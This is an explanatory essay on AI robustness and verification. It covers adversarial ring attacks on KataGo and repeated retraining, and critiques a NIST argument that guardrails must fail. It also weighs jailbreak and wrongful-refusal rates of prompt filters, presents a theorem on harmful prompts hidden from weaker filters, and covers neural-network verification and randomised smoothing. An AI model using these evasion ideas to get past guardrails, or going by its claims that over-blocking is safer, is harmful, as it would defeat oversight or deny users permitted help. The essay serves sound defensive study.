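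A second attacker, which used a ring, won 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the network's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell to 3%, and the two-stone attacker lost all of its more than 200 games.

So Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The new attacker made KataGo form a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's network. The team stopped training while the attacker was still improving, because games against a KataGo that searched more had come to require a lot of computation.

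### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have already noticed. An automated alternative is to train an attacker, retrain the defender against it, and repeat. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network and the original ring attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When the defender's results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the attacker against it.

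The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But it rarely won every game, even though the attackers otherwise played badly. After the ninth round, the researchers trained the attacker once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The final attacker had developed alongside the defender, so the researchers also tested one that had not. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned to use rings, and trained it against the finished defender. It learned its own form of ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, under 5% of the defender's total.

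The nine rounds also made the defender worse at ordinary Go, just as hardening makes image classifiers worse at their ordinary task. The 2022 network it started from won 66% of games against it when each used 4,096 visits. The defender lost skill even though Go has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attacks, since a perfect player would do both. Tseng and colleagues had chosen the game partly for that reason.

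This procedure has the same min-max form as adversarial training for image classifiers, but each attack takes far more computation. Training each Go attacker took about 570 GPU-days on average, and the defender faced only nine attackers before its final test. Over those nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, so that a defender could train against many more kinds.

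### Why the patches did not generalise

To a human, all the ring attacks pose the same problem. KataGo's stones form a ring around a weak group, and KataGo should capture that group before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the size and location of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it hardly changed how difficult the attack was for a person to stop. These differences had a large effect on the networks, which could beat one version of the attack almost every time and lose most games to the next.

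Retraining adjusts the network's weights until it judges the new examples correctly, but the network can do this without learning a general method. It might learn only to recognise the inner shape that a particular attacker favours. One attacker of the December 2023 network formed nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and the attacker's win rate dropped sharply once the training data included those positions. The attacker with the larger ring then succeeded against the updated network.

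Wu points out that the number of cases is enormous. The outcome of a fight between groups can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a repeated-capture fight, and how many groups are involved. If ten such features had three variants each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, types of fight, and each could occur in many places on the board. Ordinary self-play covers the common types well but rarely produces rings.

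Teaching the network to distrust rings wouldn't work either, because some rings are weaker than they look and others are stronger. Wu describes a looped shape called the two-headed dragon, whose two eyes look false, as if the opponent could eventually fill them. A common rule of thumb counts an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule is wrong for a two-headed dragon, because the loop protects both eyes and the group is safe.

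### Is the network design or the training to blame?

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they mostly combined information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local procedure for judging groups that fails on large rings. For example, it might add up the eyes it finds along a group in each direction. In a ring, the count could go round the loop and include the same eye several times. According to a comment on the blog post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, overcounting eyes would lead a network to rate a group as completely safe, because nearly every group in the training data with two or more eyes is safe.

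To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned from scratch by self-play and reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Without further training, the original ring attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. So convolution cannot be the only cause, although a much larger transformer might do better.

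*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that network design does matter. It compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against the original attacker, until Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further.

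Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so they make the same misjudgements. If both wrongly rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to try to capture it, and the games contain few examples that would correct the error, which is why an attacker that plays so differently is useful.

But the networks in the study by Ju and colleagues learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional network was still highly vulnerable. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of suitable examples would explain the weakness whether the training games came from people or from self-play.

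The number of examples is only part of the explanation. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the defender's games were against attackers that used rings, and it still lost to new kinds of ring attack. It probably needed more variety, since each attacker tended to settle on one way of winning and repeat it. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. One method of the second kind has worked for Stratego, a board game with far more possible lines of play than Go. They did not test either idea against ring attacks.

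### What retraining achieved

Repeating KataGo's entire training would produce an equally strong program, which would win half of its games against KataGo, so an attack is efficient only if it takes much less compute than that training. The table gives the attackers' win rates and their training compute as a share of the defender's, as calculated by Tseng and colleagues. Each attacker's compute includes the training of the earlier attackers it was built from.

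| Defender | Attacker | Visits | Win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
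| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker already had 2,223 from the original attack on KataGo. The attacker's extra training took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total.

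Retraining helped most when the program also had time to search. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the 2022 network. The two-stone trick also worked less well when KataGo searched more, though KataGo was already superhuman at 512 visits. More search helped less against the strongest ring attacks. Raising the defender's visits from 4,096 to 65,536 reduced the final attacker's win rate only from 59% to 42%.

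Attacks on retrained programs also tended to need more computation for the same win rate. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. The results since then are mixed. The attacker with the larger ring beat a network with far more retraining than the May 2023 network, yet it needed only a quarter as much extra computation as the attacker that had won 47%. The amount of computation an attack needs depends partly on luck, because an attacker can get stuck on a narrow trick that is hard to improve.

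KataGo's training site lists a larger type of network from May 2024 and a still larger one that joined the self-play in April 2026. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games. Wu said in the March 2026 interview that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions that it used to get wrong. But he still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can always make the network fail.

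In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they play better at about the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It gives no results for ring attacks. The earlier vision transformer played at the level of top humans and still lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker, so stronger play alone is not evidence that the weakness is gone.

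## Fixed rules for blocking prompts: a 2026 impossibility argument

Companies that run chatbots supplement training with guardrails, which are rules and filters that block forbidden prompts or answers. A guardrail may be a list of banned words or a second language model used to judge what the user wants.

In June 2026, NIST announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt (*Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*). Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025; published in IEEE Security & Privacy, May 2026) builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unproved. NIST compares an AI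 system's guardrails to such a set of rules.

### The proof

The argument starts with a policy that divides all possible prompts into allowed and forbidden ones. It also uses a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

Vassilev first shows that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts if prompts can be any length. If there were only finitely many forbidden prompts, one of them would have to be the longest. But adding a harmless question about the weather to the front of that prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore the question, creates a longer prompt that contains the same forbidden request. The original therefore could not have been the longest.

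The second step is about the programs that could output these prompts. A program is a string of bits, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits. Each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the following statement must be true for infinitely many of them:

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

The Kolmogorov complexity of a prompt x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A prompt that repeats one letter a million times has a very short program, but a prompt of a million random letters usually has no program much shorter than itself.

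In the last step, Vassilev describes a program that searches for a proof of this statement. It goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, shortest first, and gives each pair to the checker. When the checker accepts a proof, the program outputs that prompt and stops.

Suppose n is 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down, and the rest of the search program takes 50,000 bits. If the search succeeded, this 50,020-bit program would output x after the checker had accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than 1,000,000 bits. The search therefore never succeeds if the checker accepts only true statements. The checker cannot confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them.

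Gregory Chaitin found this form of incompleteness in the 1970s. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) relates it to Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the first number that nobody can name in under a billion words". That phrase seems to name the number in only twelve words.

### Why a forbidden prompt need not get through

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the theorem. The checker fails to prove a statement about the length of programs, but a filter only has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden.

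Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for large n no checker can prove that any of them needs a program longer than n bits. A one-line filter that looks for the word still blocks them all. The theorem also applies to a policy that forbids every prompt, which a filter can enforce by blocking everything.

The proof even assumes that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, because the search program has to go through them. Searching all strings for a proof that x is forbidden and needs a long program would remove this assumption. But the checker might fail only on the claim about program length, so this version wouldn't show that a filter misses anything either.

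The value of n at which proofs run out does not measure a guardrail's quality. Raatikainen showed that this limit depends on how the programs are numbered, and that some numberings make it zero, contrary to Chaitin's view that it reflects the power of a set of axioms. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, looks for a new way to defend Chaitin's claims about where incompleteness comes from and how far it extends. Even a successful defence would not connect program length with harm.

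Vassilev also argues, independently of the theorem, that rules based on keywords, known patterns or apparent intent will miss some harmful requests. Guardrails have to interpret human language, which is ambiguous, and people can express the same request in endless ways. Experience supports this argument. Adaptive attackers beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate.

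NIST's broader claim is therefore a reasonable prediction about filters that must judge meaning and still let ordinary users through. It is based on the nature of language and on past attacks, so it isn't a mathematical certainty about every finite set of rules.

### Finite context windows

A real model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so the number of possible prompts is huge but finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case.

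The proof has two cases. In the first, each forbidden prompt has a program of at most n bits that outputs it. The statement about program length is then false for every forbidden prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts the statement. But a checker is supposed to reject false statements, and the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

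The other possibility is that some forbidden prompt needs a longer program. The earlier search argument then works, but only if the checker is small enough, because the search program has to contain the checker. A checker could contain a table with the correct answer for every prompt that fits in the window. The search program would then be longer than n bits, and there would be no contradiction.

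A similar table could do the actual filtering, with one bit per prompt to mean "block" or "allow". The problem is therefore decidable in principle, but the table would be too large to build, because even twenty-token prompts outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Vassilev agrees that Earth does not have enough resources to test every string that fits in a modern context window.

Vassilev also points out that potentially adversarial prompts far outnumber the guardrails in a policy. That alone does not prove that the guardrails leave a gap, since the single rule against "bomb" covers an endless number of prompts. But nobody knows a short rule that matches human judgement about which requests are harmful.

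### Missed attacks and wrongful refusals

A filter typically scores each prompt and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful prompts follow one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Block scores above | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
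| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found this pattern in three language models with an added classifier. The harmful requests the models still answered and the harmless ones they newly refused both tended to lie near the classifier's boundary. But a better threshold would not have fixed every failure, because in one of the models, most of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had correctly flagged and the model answered anyway.

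A low attack success rate is therefore meaningless without the rate of wrongful refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes that refusing every prompt would reduce attack success to zero. In two models, its detector caught all the harmful prompts and flagged none of 100 harmless ones. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate on similar harmless prompts could still be as high as 3%.

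Harmless prompts that contain alarming words are especially difficult for filters. One test includes a prompt from a student who asks how not to "bomb" an exam. The filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in this test.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. If the two bell curves were 6 apart instead of 4, a threshold halfway between them would make each error rate about 0.1%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this name cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing costs by 23%.

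The next version refused only 0.05%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model, though some attacks may have worked on some of the questions. The system adds about 1% to the computation, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A probe that needs little computation checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

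Small error rates still affect many people. Suppose a service receives 2.5 billion messages a day, as ChatGPT did in 2025, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the others would stop 23,750 harmful messages and miss 1,250. It would also refuse about 1.25 million harmless messages, which would make up about 98% of all refusals.

These figures also assume that nobody keeps rewording a harmful message until it gets through.

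### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about what filters let through. It considers a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability, so it cannot block everything.

A 2026 paper proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts for some models that no filter with less computing time than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Decoding the harmful request takes more computation than the filter can do, but the model can do it. The filter therefore has to accept both kinds of prompt at nearly the same rate. If it accepts 99% of the harmless prompts, it also accepts about 99% of these harmful ones.

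The theorem shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but warn against dismissing it for that reason. In 2016, thieves used a seemingly contrived flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million.

A filter with as much computing power as the model would escape this theorem. Ball and colleagues reply that developers could then use the filter in place of the untrusted model, but would still have to ensure the filter was safe. They also prove that some harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones to any efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model. They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system has some of this access through its probe, so the theorem about prompt filters does not directly cover it.

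### Certifying safe programs

Some AI agents write programs and then run them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved in November that no gatekeeper can approve every safe program in advance if it must base its approvals on evidence that a machine can check.

Suppose we call a program safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs the action. But if the program hasn't performed the action after a million steps, it might still do so on the next one.

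The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M and then performs the forbidden action. The new program is safe only if M never stops. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every program that never stops. Programs that do stop can be identified by running them, so such a gatekeeper would make the halting problem solvable.

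Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproven when the paper appeared. Running the program for a million steps revealed no violation, but that did not settle whether it is safe.

Any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about the same length. This program searches for evidence that the rules approve it and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rules can never approve it, and it searches forever without performing the forbidden action.

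In this theorem, unlike Vassilev's, the unprovable statement is about safety itself. But the resulting error is refusing a safe program. A gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe program by accepting only programs it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle points to a checker for extensions to an operating system's core that works this way. A chatbot could do the same by answering only prompts in a few approved forms, but it would be much less useful.

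A time limit makes the problem decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the full time. But a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster than that. A program could run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, so any prediction that arrived before the time ran out would be wrong.

Such cases are rare among programs not designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones at the longest length, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

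### Building from parts already proved safe

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably. They argue that developers can instead build systems from parts they have proved safe, combining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers is certain to finish. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impossible in practice for a chatbot, although engineers have proved useful properties of some small networks without testing every input. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never finish, but limiting the number of steps ensures that it does.

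Harmlessness is harder to preserve than a guarantee that a program will finish. Two answers may be harmless separately but dangerous together, so a proof that each part is harmless may not hold for the whole. Melo and colleagues suggest running a judge program on every output and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. The system then always satisfies the judge, but they recognise that the main difficulty is defining a judge that captures what people want. If the judge failed to detect some kinds of harm, it would approve harmful outputs, even though the proof that the system satisfies the judge would still be valid.

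In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can modify itself. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no general method can guarantee safety across all the configurations the system might turn into.

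A developer who releases fixed versions can check each one before release and does not need such a guarantee. The objection matters more for a system that rewrites itself freely. Developers could allow only changes that preserve the proof, as Melo and colleagues' approach suggests, but this would limit how the system could change.

### Monitoring and updating

NIST recommends that organisations maintain their guardrails continually instead of installing them once and leaving them alone. Red teams should keep looking for new adversarial prompts, and developers should update the guardrails whenever the teams find one. Organisations should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

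This is good advice even though the theorem does not prove that every filter has a gap. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt, and that prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against new ones. Anthropic's researchers found two kinds of attack that got past the first version of their classifiers before they built the second version.

But updates do not always make attacks much harder, as attacks on retrained versions of KataGo showed. New rules can also increase wrongful refusals. If 100 rules each blocked a different 0.05% of harmless prompts, together they would block 5%.

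Organisations that monitor AI systems often have records scattered across different systems and struggle to notice gradual declines in performance, according to a March 2026 NIST report described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. They also lack widely accepted standards for monitoring tools and good ways to share information about incidents.

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May 2026 on responding to AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concern that ordinary security software may not detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can respond differently the next time. If an attacker takes over an agent that uses several online services, disconnecting one computer may not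 stop it, so the organisation may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and access rights.

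## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a property for every input

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

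The designers worked out the advice in advance with dynamic programming, which starts from the possible outcomes of an encounter and works backwards to find the best advice at each earlier moment. This produces a table with a score for each piece of advice in each situation. Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains that such tables get very large because a situation has many dimensions. ACAS Xu has seven: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. With 20 values for each of the first five, nine for the time and five for the previous advice, a table would need 144 million rows.

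The real table took up 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time, that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the other five numbers and returns five scores, the lowest of which marks the best advice. It has 300 switching units, arranged in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and passes on relu(x) = max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

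Engineers can check a table row by row, but a network also gives advice for every situation between the rows. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the networks. By the rule of three, 1.5 million encounters without a failure would show only that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 500,000 encounters, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

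### Ranges instead of single inputs

A proof can cover every input by working with ranges of numbers. Take a tiny network with one input x, which can be anywhere between −1 and 1:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value each unit could have. Here relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. These bounds hold for every x, but they are wider than necessary because no single x makes both units equal 1.

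Splitting the range of x at zero makes the bounds on y exact. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and y = −x. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and y = x. In both cases, y ranges from 0 to 1. This proves, for example, that y never exceeds 1.5, which the interval bounds alone could not show.

Sloping lines can sometimes prove the same bound without a split. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so y cannot exceed 1. The lines give a tighter bound than intervals because their slopes reflect that one unit falls as the other rises.

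With 300 units, each on or off, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid most of them by pruning. If the bounds show that a unit is always on within some region, the solver doesn't need to split it into on and off cases there. If the bounds prove the property for the whole region, the solver can skip every further split inside it.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, looks for an input that breaks the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers satisfying a list of linear equations and limits. Reluplex gives every unit a trial value, even if some values break the max(0, x) rule, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds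 determined whether each of the others was on or off.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The table lists the properties that Katz and colleagues checked, with the total computing time for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
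| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. As 3, for another set of situations | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Consistent advice in one region | 1 | Proved | 50 |
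| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Consistent advice in one region | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Consistent advice in one region | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Property 1 needed about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny number compared with 2³⁰⁰.

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already given signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so they changed their minds about requiring the property and left the networks as they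 were.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. Around one of their five test inputs, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 per value that altered the advice, and proved that no change of 0.025 or less could do so. Around another, it took 6 seconds to rule out such changes up to 0.01 and about four hours to rule them out up to 0.1. Larger regions take longer because more units can switch on or off within them, which creates more cases to check. Proving that small changes never alter the advice for any input requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and Reluplex managed this only for small networks.

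### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether any input breaks a property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is easy, because one can run the network on it, but finding an input that breaks the property is as hard as solving a large family of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

In one such puzzle, the solver must make each of several statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. A typical condition is "a or b or not c". We can turn this puzzle into a network by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

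relu(c − a − b)

equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs might also take values such as 0.5, so for each input x the network adds the penalty x − relu(2x − 1). Between 0 and 1, this penalty is zero only at the two ends.

The network's output is the sum of these terms, and it is zero only if the inputs solve the puzzle. The property "the output is always above zero" therefore holds only if the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every puzzle quickly, including those with 100 statements and 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

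This obstacle is weaker than undecidability, because a verifier for these networks always finishes if it has enough time. The result also concerns the worst case. In 2026, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, included 100 random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 statements each. Four of the 13 programs solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

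### The 2026 verification competition

The competition also used the ACAS Xu networks. It applied the first four properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, which made 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three programs solved every case, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in the other 47.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates sloping bounds like those above on a graphics chip and splits cases where necessary. It took about two seconds per network for property 1, while Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours. Reluplex had run out of time on property 7, but α,β-CROWN showed that the property is false by finding a violation in 0.37 seconds. Properties 3 and 4 each failed on three networks. These must be the three that Katz and colleagues left out, since they had proved both properties for the other 42.

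The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the test sets. For the photographs, the property is that no change within a small limit alters the label. The sentence classifiers take sentences that another model has converted into 30 numbers each.

| Test set | Weights | Input values | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0% |
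| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 11.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 38.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed. The transformers are much smaller, but their operations are more complicated than simple switches. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer test set, also left out questions that were easy to verify.

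Across 24 test sets, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions correctly, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions concerned the small sentence classifiers, so this figure is weak evidence of how it performs on large networks. It answered only 63% of 60 questions chosen to include very hard ones.

Those 60 questions came from six image classifiers that developers had trained to be easy to verify. The best of them for the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is provably correct on 35.49% of test photographs. The best robust accuracy measured by attacks is 75.28%, for a different network. More computing time would not close this gap, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the photographs. Training a network to be verifiable greatly reduces its accuracy, and this one labels only 57.19% of the photographs correctly even without an attack.

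Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and a program called NeuralSAT did so 94 times. If a program wrongly reports a proof, the organisers notice only if another program finds a violation. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may all be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. This set of questions is also unlikely to expose a false proof, because its proposers had also left out the questions for which they could find a violation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

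### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a statistical method that can give a guarantee for large image classifiers without examining the network's units. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise for each pixel value is drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that leads to this formula: the smoothed answer stays the same for any change shorter than

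R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Length is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat". The arrangement that most helps an attacker has a flat boundary, with every "cat" on one side and every other label on the other. Since 1% of the copies fall beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations of the noise from the photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph straight towards the boundary must move it that far before the share of copies labelled "cat" drops to 50% and another label can win.

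Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat", the rule of three gives a p of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is 1.37. With 100,000 copies and no exceptions, R rises only to about 2.0. The rule works well here because the developer draws the noise and so knows its distribution. An attacker can choose how to alter the photograph but not the noise added afterwards.

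The certified changes are often small. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over a photograph with 3,072 values, moves each value by about 5 brightness steps. The standard attack of 8 steps per value can reach a length of 1.74, which this certificate does not cover. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs against changes shorter than 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each value by about a third of a step. At the time, no other certification method had been shown to work on ImageNet.

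Each certificate also applies to only one photograph, so a new photograph needs a new set of noisy copies. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacked images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, each with a certificate that the classifier will give the same wrong answer for every nearby image.

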